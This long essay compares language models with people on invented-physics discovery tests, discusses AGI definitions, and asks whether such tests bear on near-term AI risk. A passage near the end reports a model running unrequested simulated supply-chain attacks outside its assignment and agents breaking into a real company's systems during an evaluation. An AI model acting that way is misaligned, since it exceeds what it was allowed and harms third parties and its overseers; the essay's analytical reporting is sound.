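| Test-taker | Reasoning | Knowledge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Person B | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Model | 20 | 140 | 90 |

The test ranks reasoning correctly among people like A and B, since those who reason better also know more. An examiner with data only from people would see no problem with it. But the model ties with B even though it reasons half as well as A.

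In 2003, long before ChatGPT, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It could only answer the usual types of question they had written it to handle, whereas a person with the same scores could also hold a conversation or plan a journey.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault argue that a test which measures intelligence accurately, completely and exclusively in people will work for models straight away. That is true almost by definition, but it is very hard to establish from human data that a test measures only intelligence, because people's abilities tend to rise and fall together. They also argue that if a test gives models absurd scores, as IQ tests do, it must be imperfect for people. The imperfection may be slight, though. For example, a mental arithmetic test could rank schoolchildren reasonably well by general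 ability, even though a pocket calculator would get full marks.

In a footnote, they nearly pose the problem of invariance themselves. They describe each person by a function f(x, t), the probability of completing task x within time t, and each model by a function g(x). They then ask whether, for every model, there is some person with some time limit who would succeed and fail on the same tasks. If so, it would make sense to say the model performs like that person in a hurry. They call this plausible but not guaranteed, and want data on many people and models to test it.

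Psychologists usually check for invariance by looking at whether the same questions are hard for both groups. Starburst's eras can't provide that check, because better instruments should make the later eras easier for any solver. It would be better to compare which parts of the law each player finds first and which wrong laws each proposes. If people and models got stuck on the same false ideas, that would be some evidence that the game makes the same demands on both.

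The original argument about the "dumb person" depends more than it seems to on invariance, meaning that a score indicates the same thing for a model as for a person. If models were using superhuman knowledge to solve the late eras, as Lenthall-Cleary suspected, a score of 17 didn't mean the same thing for both, and the comparison with people of low ability fails for that era. The models also failed at era 15, but that would be a sign of weak reasoning only if nothing else stopped them, such as trouble following long lists of numbers, which a person might avoid by drawing a diagram. The evidence from late 2024 supports the claim that models couldn't yet solve a puzzle that some people could, but it would take much more evidence to show that they reasoned like a particular kind of person.

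### How well do people find hidden rules?

Psychologists have given people puzzles like this since 1960, and the results make failure look much more ordinary. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. The students could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each obeyed it. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt sure.

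The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 students (21%) announced it without announcing a wrong rule first. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. Wason described the students as intelligent young adults.

A typical student might suspect that the numbers had to go up in twos and try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets obey the real rule, so the student hears "yes" each time and grows more confident. Trying 1, 2, 3 would refute the guess at once. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that testing examples that fit one's guess is often sensible, but fails here because the real rule is broader than the guess. If the rule had been narrower, such as "increasing in twos and below 20", the student would soon have heard "no". Wason's 21% therefore comes from a puzzle on which an often sensible habit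 fails, and is not a general measure of how well people infer rules.

The way the task is presented also matters greatly. In 1980 Ryan Tweney, Michael Doherty and colleagues told students to look for two rules, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all other sets, called "MED". The puzzle was logically the same, but about 60% of the students now got the rule right at their first announcement. People's scores can evidently change as much with the presentation as GPT-5.5's did in DiscoverPhysics when Zhao and colleagues gave it a better procedure.

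The same psychologists also ran what may be the closest human counterpart to the physics tests. In *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1977), Clifford Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney had students fire particles across a computer screen containing shapes of different brightness, some of which stopped the particles. The first displays suggested that triangles stopped them, but the real cause was brightness. When the students chose where to make further observations, most of their choices favoured displays that would probably confirm their first idea over displays that would test an alternative. Telling them to look for disconfirming evidence made little difference. Students who did find clear evidence against their incorrect law usually rejected it.

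Their second universe, described in a 1978 paper, was much harder. Sixteen students each spent about ten hours trying to work out how a larger collection of objects deflected the particles. None found the full law. Some had been taught to test hypotheses by trying to refute them, but they did no better than the others. The students often kept or revived ideas that their own results had contradicted.

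Ten hours is close to the time that the faster Starburst players needed, and these were university students. By the reasoning behind the "dumb person" remark, anyone who watched only this experiment could have concluded that students can't reason about new physics. More likely, the law was too hard to find in ten hours. A model can fail to find an invented law for the same reason, and nobody can rule that out without the distribution of human results on that law.

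People also struggle with laws they have lived under all their lives. In a 1980 study, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. About a third of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and about half did for a spiral one. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), McCloskey reported on another problem, in which a walking person drops a ball. Only 45% of students knew that the ball keeps moving forward as it falls, and most of the others thought it drops straight down.

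McCloskey argued that many people hold a theory like the medieval idea of impetus, in which a push gives an object an internal force that gradually runs out. Some of his students had taken physics courses and still gave such answers, much as models that state an altered law sometimes calculate with the standard one. In 1986 Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander found that familiarity also mattered. People did better on a problem about water coming out of a curled hose than on one about a ball in a tube, although the physics is the same. People's accuracy, like GPT-4's on the Alice problem, can depend on details that shouldn't matter.

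This research complicates any ranking of people and models on invented physics. In Zhang's F = mv world, a body stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Someone who has never studied physics may find that natural, while a physicist has to set aside years of training. If so, the less educated person could score higher, and the ranking would reflect how well each player's habits suit the invented world.

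### Can a common scale describe uneven abilities?

Many people doubt that any single comparison between AI systems and people makes sense, because the systems' abilities are so uneven. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could play at grandmaster level in the 1990s but could do nothing else. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, another of Lenthall-Cleary's posts, observes that ChatGPT can analyse differential equations better than most people with a mathematics degree, yet fails to cite a reference correctly. Lenthall-Cleary replies that the example about references is no longer quite fair, though even the best systems don't cite them reliably.

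Models are uneven even within reasoning. In the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was "ordinary smart" by Starburst's labels but could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, though some members of the public had solved each one. It would be surprising for the same person to get both results, though not to get either one alone.

Someone who does badly on one reasoning test will probably do badly on others, because these abilities are correlated in people. Calling a model a "dumb person" invites readers to predict the same of the model. But we can't assume that these correlations hold for models, and Lenthall-Cleary's own data suggest that they don't even hold across different companies' models.

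Lenthall-Cleary compared the Starburst ratings with METR's time horizons. Among OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to o3 and o4-mini, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the rating. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models followed a line of similar slope, but they could handle longer tasks than OpenAI models with the same rating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower Starburst rating than its predecessor, 3.5 Sonnet, but a longer horizon. The comparison covers few models, the ratings are rough, and Lenthall-Cleary warns that the drop in rating could be noise. If the pattern is real, we need to know which company made a model to predict its other abilities from its Starburst rating.

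A common scale can be useful without capturing everything. METR's scale of time horizons is one example, and its limits are well known. According to a review of the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR sets the length of a task at the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If two people took one hour and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. A third person who gave up would not affect the figure, so the scale describes people who can do the work, not the whole population. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors says that people often overstate its precision. The author still stands by the core results and describes a horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% chance of success. This definition concerns work and doesn't require the model to resemble any person.

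Lenthall-Cleary also has a practical reason for comparing models with people. Some definitions of AGI require matching the best human in every field, which lets people treat AGI as distant even though almost no human would meet the definition. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* proposes several levels instead. "Baby AGI" would solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" would reason as well as the average person, and "strong AGI" could do everything the average person can do on a computer. Lenthall-Cleary thinks that baby AGI already exists and weak AGI nearly does. Because these levels separate reasoning from other abilities, they allow for a model being better at some things than others, which the phrase "dumb person" did not.

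Others dispute that the average person is the right standard. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that wanting to set a bar most humans wouldn't pass shows how much progress there has been. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, compares that standard to a basketball hoop lowered from ten feet to seven. He points out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person.

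Legg and Marcus are answering different questions. Whether a machine can replace a typical worker depends on how well typical workers perform, but someone relying on it as a tool needs to know how often it is wrong. Judging by the students in the 1978 universe, the average person may not be a demanding standard for reasoning about invented laws.

A sound comparison would name the task, the people and the conditions. For example, a researcher could say that a model found the law sooner than 70 of 100 randomly chosen adults, who had the same data and two hours. Others could check that claim, and it would remain true even if the model did badly at something else.

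## Do invented laws tell us anything about discovery in real physics?

Invented laws test only part of what physicists do when they discover a real one. The maker of a puzzle knows the answer and can make sure the observations reveal it. There may also be few possible answers. If a solver knows that a force depends on two masses and a distance, and that each exponent is a multiple of one half between −3 and 3, there are 13³ = 2,197 possible laws, which a program can check in a moment.

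Nobody has such a list for the real world. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley timed light along two perpendicular paths. They expected a difference caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, but found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel, which would hide the effect. At the Earth's orbital speed, they would need to shrink by only five parts in a billion. Einstein instead made the constant speed of light a principle and no longer needed the ether. Physicists couldn't use the experiment to choose between the two explanations because both accounted for its result.

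*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. It credits AI with discoveries of the first two kinds but says that no AI has yet successfully introduced a new principle. Most tests with invented laws require the model to find an equation, which is the second kind of discovery. Even DiscoverPhysics, in which the best models never proposed invisible particles, uses ideas that physicists already had.

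These tests are still relevant to much of ordinary science. The British research agency ARIA describes Albert, a system that uses instruments to explore virtual environments with altered laws, in *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*. ARIA built it partly to think about how useful AI-run laboratories would be. Such laboratories need to choose experiments and interpret results far more often than they need a new principle.

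### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test based on a real discovery. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

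Existing models can't be used for the test because their training data already contains the answer. Panchekha adds that, for discoveries like relativity, scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that would lead a model to them. Asking a model to describe gravity as curved space reveals the main idea, and asking it to improve physics hardly narrows the search. Even mentioning the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit is a hint, since astronomers then suspected that an undiscovered planet caused it.

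The date causes another problem. Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. In 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. With G for the gravitational constant, M and R for the Sun's mass and radius, and c for the speed of light, the two theories give these angles for light that just grazes the Sun:

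| Theory | Formula | Angle in arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's argument of 1911 | 2GM/(c²R) | 0.87 |
| General relativity | 4GM/(c²R) | 1.75 |

A model trained on everything published by the end of 1911 could copy the smaller figure from Einstein's paper. Producing the larger figure would be much better evidence of discovery, but the model would still have started with one of Einstein's main ideas. Testing whether it could also find that idea would require a cutoff before 1907.

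Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers could test a model on a recent discovery that should not be in its training data. They could then use a modern model without needing a library of old text. But they would have to wait for a suitable discovery, and the test would not work on newer models trained on that discovery.

### What have models trained on old text done?

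Several groups have trained models only on historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion adjustable values, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion adjustable values and a corpus of 54 billion tokens.

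The closest result to a test with invented laws comes from programming. Levine and colleagues showed their historical models example programs in Python, a language created decades after their training cutoff, and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved a few, always with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For one problem, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is modest evidence that a model can use rules from outside its training text, because the examples showed it most of what it needed.

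Levine and colleagues raise the question of general relativity but report no test of it. Shalyt and colleagues mention that a project called *Machina Mirabilis* recently attempted Hassabis's test but don't report that it succeeded.

A failure by the historical models would mean little at present because they are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

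| Model | Latest training text | Easy questions (%) | Hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

The tests are partly unfair to the older models because they include questions that made no sense in 1930. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web pages, removing those questions roughly halved the difference in their scores on tests of knowledge. But a model that does little better than chance on school science can't realistically be expected to discover general relativity.

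More historical text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which solved Starburst only in era 18. The best historical model we can now expect would therefore probably fail much easier tests of discovery than Hassabis's.

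The text is also poorly suited to physics. General library books make up about 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and the Royal Society's scientific papers make up 0.13%. Both corpora are almost entirely in English, but Einstein and many other leading physicists of the time published in German. Scanning errors also make training less efficient. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

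Later knowledge also enters the training data through misdated modern documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce later knowledge, because developers normally use examples or judgements from modern models. To limit this, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of common ones, came from the historical passage the answer was based on.

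Modern text in the training data is easy to recognise if it mentions the United Nations, but a modern footnote about curved space in an old geometry book could spoil Hassabis's test without anybody noticing.

### Does a new hypothesis require physical experience?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity even with everything Einstein knew. It accepts that they are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they lack abduction, the ability to propose a new explanation for a surprising fact. Physicists used abduction when they proposed dark matter to explain the motion of galaxies.

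Zahavy's argument is based on how Einstein developed general relativity. In 1907, Newton's law of gravity fitted almost every observation, so a system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction couldn't supply the new principles either, because it needs principles to start from. Zahavy argues that Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating lift. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have only words for such experiences. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act.

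Having few prediction errors isn't the same as having no clues, though. If mᵢ is a body's resistance to acceleration and m_g is how strongly gravity pulls on it, the body falls with acceleration

a = (m_g/mᵢ) × g

Bodies made of different materials fall together only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is the same for all of them, and experiments had confirmed that it was to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory, this is a coincidence. But in a rocket accelerating through empty space, the floor also reaches all released objects at the same time, whatever they are made of. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, as Einstein proposed, bodies fall together for the same reason in both cases.

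This whole argument can be written as text, and the measurements had been published. Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at a distance, also conflicted with special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that a model could find contradictions of this kind. This does not show that a model would have come up with the lift thought experiment, but it weakens the claim that only something with physical experience could.

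Zahavy's evidence about Einstein's thinking comes largely from Einstein's recollections, and the paper reports no experiments on language models. Tests with invented laws provide some experimental evidence. Models' failure to suggest invisible particles in DiscoverPhysics fits Zahavy's view that they are poor at abduction. But a lack of physical experience is unlikely to be the cause, since people proposed dark matter without ever having felt it. Zhao and colleagues' procedure for comparing rival hypotheses also helped GPT-5.5 pass far more of the worlds, without any simulated sensations. That improvement is hard to explain if models are structurally unable to form explanatory hypotheses, although people designed the procedure.

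Zahavy also writes that the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, already require an abductive leap, though they lack the physical side. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to mastering the ARC-AGI-3 games. But it rarely discovered the altered law when it could experiment freely in a simulated room, so access to a simulated world is evidently not enough. This isn't a direct test of Zahavy's remedy, because GPT-6 Astra controlled the room from outside and had not learned physics from inside it.

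The results therefore count against the broad claim that language models can't form new explanations. They don't settle the narrower claim that models can't invent a principle for which no words exist yet, because the tests with invented laws don't require models to do this.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that novel ideas are easy to produce and that the rare skill is judging which ones are worth years of work. Einstein persisted with relativity for a decade, whereas developers train models to give answers that most experts would find plausible. Scientists seldom write down how they judge which ideas to pursue, so models have little text to learn from.

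Invented worlds could serve as a control. If AI systems could find simple theories in them but still made no comparable advances in real physics, part of the obstacle might be that the remaining physical laws are too complex or too hard to test. That inference would hold only if the invented worlds required ideas as new as the ones physics now needs, and current invented worlds don't.

### How do models do on real research problems?

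CritPt tests models on physics research without requiring a historic discovery. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, more than 50 physicists wrote its 71 main problems, which resemble small research projects for someone starting out in the field. The problems are unpublished, and experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one. Software marks the answers, which take forms that are hard to guess, such as formulas or programs.

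GPT-5.2 led around the start of 2026 with 11.6%. By 21 October, GPT-5.6 Sol was first with 32.3%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, according to AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs 70 of the original problems without a harness, so these scores may understate what models can do with better tools. It separately reports results for a revised version, CritPt v2.

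CritPt is closer to a physicist's daily work than Starburst is, but its problem writers still choose the questions and know the answers. A high score would show that a model can carry out a well-defined project within existing theory.

Models have also contributed to previously unknown results. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a new formula for a scattering amplitude, a quantity that physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way. According to Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, people identified the problem, and the model simplified complicated expressions and generalised them. The paper's main result was that the amplitude is not zero, which Anthropic considers interesting even without the simpler formula. The human authors checked the formula themselves and released the work as a preprint before any journal had reviewed it.

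As in NewtonBench, the model in this work had to find a compact formula that covers many particular cases, but here no examiner had the formula in advance. The work is good evidence that a model can contribute to theoretical physics, although people supplied the theory and the question.

Zhang makes the same point about AI in science generally, including work that had more outside checking. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians helped verify the result. But people had stated the problem and decided what would count as a solution.

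### Do the same models do well on both?

The available scores don't settle whether invented laws tell us anything about discovery in real physics. GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on CritPt but about 11 points behind it on the altered laws in SciLaws-Bench. If the two tests measured the same ability, we would expect the same model to lead on both. However, two models are too few to show a pattern, and Huang and colleagues ran SciLaws-Bench at medium reasoning effort, which may have lowered one model's score more than the other's.

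A better study would run both tests on the same models with the same effort and tools. With the fourteen models Huang and colleagues used, the correlation between the two scores would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation could mislead if the models came from different years, because newer models do better on almost everything. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would give a clearer answer.

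## Does the case for a near-term threat depend on these tests?

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault started testing language models partly to find out how worried they should be about AI. In late 2024 the answer seemed obvious to them, because a system that couldn't solve a puzzle most people could solve did not look like a threat to anyone. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A serious threat from AI requires roughly human-level reasoning about new problems.
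2. Inferring a law one has never seen is a fair sample of that reasoning.
3. Current models can't do it.

The sceptic's premises show only that current models are not a serious threat. To conclude that no serious threat will emerge in the next few years, the sceptic must also assume that models won't soon learn to do what they can't do now. In Lenthall-Cleary's case, that assumption proved false within months.

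The third premise has also become hard to defend. In 2025, GPT-5 found 90% of the easy laws in NewtonBench when they were presented in isolation, although the best models of 2026 still often miss hidden causes. Sceptics now have to say how hard a law a model must find to count as dangerous, and why.

### What the sceptics claimed

More careful versions of the argument appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people debate the risks of AI. The debate there is largely about when AI will reach a given level of capability.

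*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from June 2024, asked whether language models might be fundamentally incapable of general reasoning, which it defined as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. If they were, it argued, dangerous AI was at least one major breakthrough away. The author found it hard to imagine an AI system carrying out a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with its fellow conspirators.

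The evidence came from tests of rearranging coloured blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving the ARC visual puzzles. Models did badly on all three, and almost completely failed the block puzzles when researchers disguised them with unfamiliar words. Some of this evidence was poor. A commenter found a meeting problem whose official solution relied on a travel time missing from the question. The author also conceded that a person could hardly have read the most heavily disguised block puzzles.

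Even then, the author thought it 65% likely that the current approach, with added tools, would lead to original AI research. Four months later, in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), the same author forecast a shorter timeline. OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better on both the plain and the disguised block puzzles, which the author took as significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

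Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025) starts from failures that seem odd given what else models can do. In a story Sotala wrote with Claude, a character left an item in a jacket in the closet and later touched it in her pocket. Another user repeatedly beat o1 at noughts and crosses with the same strategy.

Sotala also gave several models a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board and asked for the smallest number of moves. The pieces have to travel 15 squares in total and each move covers one square, so any solution takes at least 15 moves. GPT-4.5 answered 30. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost track of the pieces, but when Sotala began by asking it how to solve such puzzles in general, it wrote a program that found a 15-move solution.

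Sotala was certain that developers could train models to do any of these tasks, but it worried him that all the models' other training had not been enough. If that training didn't prepare them for problems this simple, he argued, it wouldn't prepare them for truly new ones. He therefore considered forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years implausible without a breakthrough.

Commenters soon reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the sliding puzzle. Sotala had already written that such successes would not change his view at all. He had also been 70% confident that reasoning models would not alter the overall picture, but the discussion led him to cut this to 30% at most, after he worked out how longer training in reasoning might teach a model to check its own work. He still expected that language models would need at least a few more breakthroughs to reach AGI. *4 scenarios and 2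 modifiers* (October 2025) cited his examples to support the view that models lack some distinct human capability.

Harth's *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) connects reasoning to danger most directly. Harth thinks the brain has one process for generating thoughts and another for assessing them, and that language models have only the first. In his view, they therefore struggle with sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. He considers such reasoning essential for hard research and for any scenario in which AI kills everyone.

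Harth tracked models' progress with a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Exactly four of the cards, all adjacent, must each have two neighbours whose numbers match each other. One answer is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong, while by early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 could solve it by reasoning. Harth estimated that the best models could then manage about four consecutive steps, a figure he admits he made up, and put AGI more than ten years away.

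One commenter replied that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every four to six months. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or three and a half years at the slower rate. Harth doubted that progress would be exponential and expected models to gain reliable steps at a roughly constant rate.

Progress on software tasks over the following year supported the commenter's view. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR recalls predicting that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The forecaster doesn't take that number literally, since METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need to complete them.

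Harth can answer that the results of these tasks are easy to check, and that he had already called such tasks the easiest kind of sequential reasoning. He thinks the hardest kind is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about, such as dietary fibre, a single idea that covers many different molecules. A commenter on Harth's post agreed that people had developed a series of concepts, each building on earlier ones, from addition up to modular arithmetic, and had given them to the models ready-made.

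This part of Harth's case has held up better. Shalyt and colleagues likewise found that no AI had successfully introduced a new physical principle. But most tests with invented laws don't require one, so they can't confirm or refute his main reason for expecting a long wait. Harth thought two or three years would mostly settle part of his view, namely whether sequential reasoning was a single trick that models could quickly extend to a thousand steps.

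### The Starburst alarm

Lenthall-Cleary said in advance that a model solving Starburst at era 15 would count against the sceptical argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less than two months after the prediction that models of its generation would fail. In response, Lenthall-Cleary started preparing for a disaster and offered to lend Gaboriault a gun, but Gaboriault thought it was too soon for that.

The two had long planned to get land in the woods if they saw a serious chance of catastrophe in the near future. They thought it might help after a cyberattack, an AI-assisted biological attack, a failed AI takeover or a nuclear war brought on by competition over AI, but they didn't expect it to protect them from a takeover by superhuman AI.

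They chose era 9 as the signal to act. By their labels, a model that reached era 9 would reason much better than an ordinary smart person, and they assumed that AI companies had stronger unreleased models. In April 2026, the best affordable model had reached era 8.

By then, however, Lenthall-Cleary was no longer sure that era 9 was the right warning sign. The friends had chosen it when they expected intelligence to be the hardest thing to build. In Lenthall-Cleary's view, models had instead reached roughly average human reasoning while still lacking other abilities most people have, such as carrying out a long plan. Lenthall-Cleary leaned towards thinking that a model could reach era 9 and still be unable to replace a remote worker, and was unsure whether intelligence alone would make such a model dangerous.

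That is a larger change of mind than the one in March 2025. Crossing the reasoning threshold refuted the claim that models couldn't reason about anything new, but it did not affect the first premise. The later doubt is about the link between reasoning and danger.

### Does it matter when a threshold is set?

A test result should change our beliefs about whether models have general reasoning only if that result is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that models lack general reasoning, and that they would fail a new test 90% of the time if they lack it and 30% of the time if they have it. A failure should then raise our estimate that they lack it to 75%. Once a test is public, developers may train their models on it, and then a model will pass whether or not it has general reasoning.

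| Result | Chance that models lack general reasoning |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| The model fails the new test | 75% |
| The model passes the new test | 12.5% |
| It fails, then a later model passes after training on the test | 75% |

Sotala's position corresponds to the last row. He published his examples and expected companies to fix them, so he can count the original failures as evidence while giving little weight to later successes on the same examples. But he has to count successes on new tests of the same kind, because the failures could have raised his confidence only if some other result could have lowered it.

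Sotala says he would change his mind if larger models again became better at generalising at the rate they once did, but he doesn't say how to measure this. His examples came from everyday use and other people's anecdotes, and he gives no count of the tasks that models got right. Anyone who collects only failures will find some, however able the model is.

Starburst largely avoids both problems, since Lenthall-Cleary chose the test and the pass mark before the result, and the post that revealed details of the law came out only afterwards. But choosing a pass mark in advance doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. Solving era 15 was a reasonable sign that a model could infer an unfamiliar law, but treating era 9 as a sign of danger also depends on an untested assumption about what a model with that much reasoning ability could do.

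Lenthall-Cleary expressed doubts about era 9 before any known model had reached it, so they weren't an excuse for ignoring an unwelcome result. But no new threshold has replaced era 9. Lenthall-Cleary suggests that the technology game, which no person had yet played to the end, could serve as a test of long-term action. Until somebody sets a pass mark for that game or a similar one, testers might not know what to conclude if a model reaches era 9.

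### Harm that needs no new law

The first premise fails most clearly for cyberattacks. If a program reserves space for a 16-character name but never checks the length, a longer name can overwrite whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. Finding it in a program that nobody has examined closely takes skill and patience in applying a known rule to new code, but it doesn't require discovering a law.

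LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported in 2026 that language models had found vulnerabilities in critical open-source software, including the Linux kernel, with much less supporting software than before. As recently as February, Daniel Stenberg of the curl project was still complaining publicly about incorrect security reports written with language models.

TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that the victim will later install. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks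 were simulated, so they show what the model could do without its safeguards, not how often it would succeed against a defended company. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems, as METR later reported.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. The same model usually failed to discover the altered law in the free-exploration test. If OpenAI's classification is right, a model can have dangerous cyber capabilities while still being poor at finding unfamiliar laws without help.

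Every network is different, so an attacker must solve new problems all the time. A defender of the first premise could cite this, but doing so changes what the premise means, because a network can be new to a model even though the rules that govern it are familiar. A model that handles this kind of novelty well might still fail in the dark matter world of DiscoverPhysics, where it has to infer the existence of something it can't see.

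The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming. The only randomised trial so far of whether language models help novices with laboratory work found no significant uplift. It may have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, so its result may not apply to those of late 2026. The trial also doesn't support the first premise. Laboratory work depends on practical technique as well as knowledge, and a novice who keeps contaminating a cell culture needs better technique, which a model's ability to infer the laws of an invented universe would not provide.

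AI companies mostly define their own thresholds by type of harm. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for *novel* chemical or biological weapons. Discovery matters much more for the novel weapons threshold than for helping such attackers. Even for novel weapons, a test with an invented universe would be an indirect measure, since designing a weapon depends on real chemistry and biology.

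### What a model can lack and still pass

A good score on these tests doesn't reliably indicate a serious threat either. Lenthall-Cleary compares current models to a smart person with encyclopaedic knowledge who is scatterbrained, plans badly over long periods and has trouble with long-term memory. Such a person might do well in a puzzle game but couldn't run a secret project for a year.

Memory is a problem because a model's weights stay fixed after training. It can use what it learned earlier in the same session, but it can carry information into later sessions only through notes that its harness saves. A Starburst game takes place within one session, so it doesn't test whether a model can build on months of experience.

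Reliability matters more as a plan gets longer. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. If a model gets each step wrong 5% of the time, it will usually fail a task that requires 15 correct steps, even if no single step is beyond it. But the result also depends on how many errors the model catches and corrects. In Zhang's study, the models' reviews reported an error in 8 of the 30 trials that contained a failure, or 27%. We can apply that rate as a rough illustration, assuming that errors are independent and that the model corrects every error it catches:

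| Share of errors caught | Chance of completing 15 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 0.6% |
| 27% | 57% | 2% |
| 90% | 93% | 61% |

Harth argues that someone who thinks about a problem for a month makes many mistakes, but these hardly affect the outcome if the person reliably notices them. A model that is good at noticing its errors could therefore carry out long plans even if it still made mistakes in individual steps. Most tests with invented laws score only the final answer, so they don't separately measure how well a model notices its errors.

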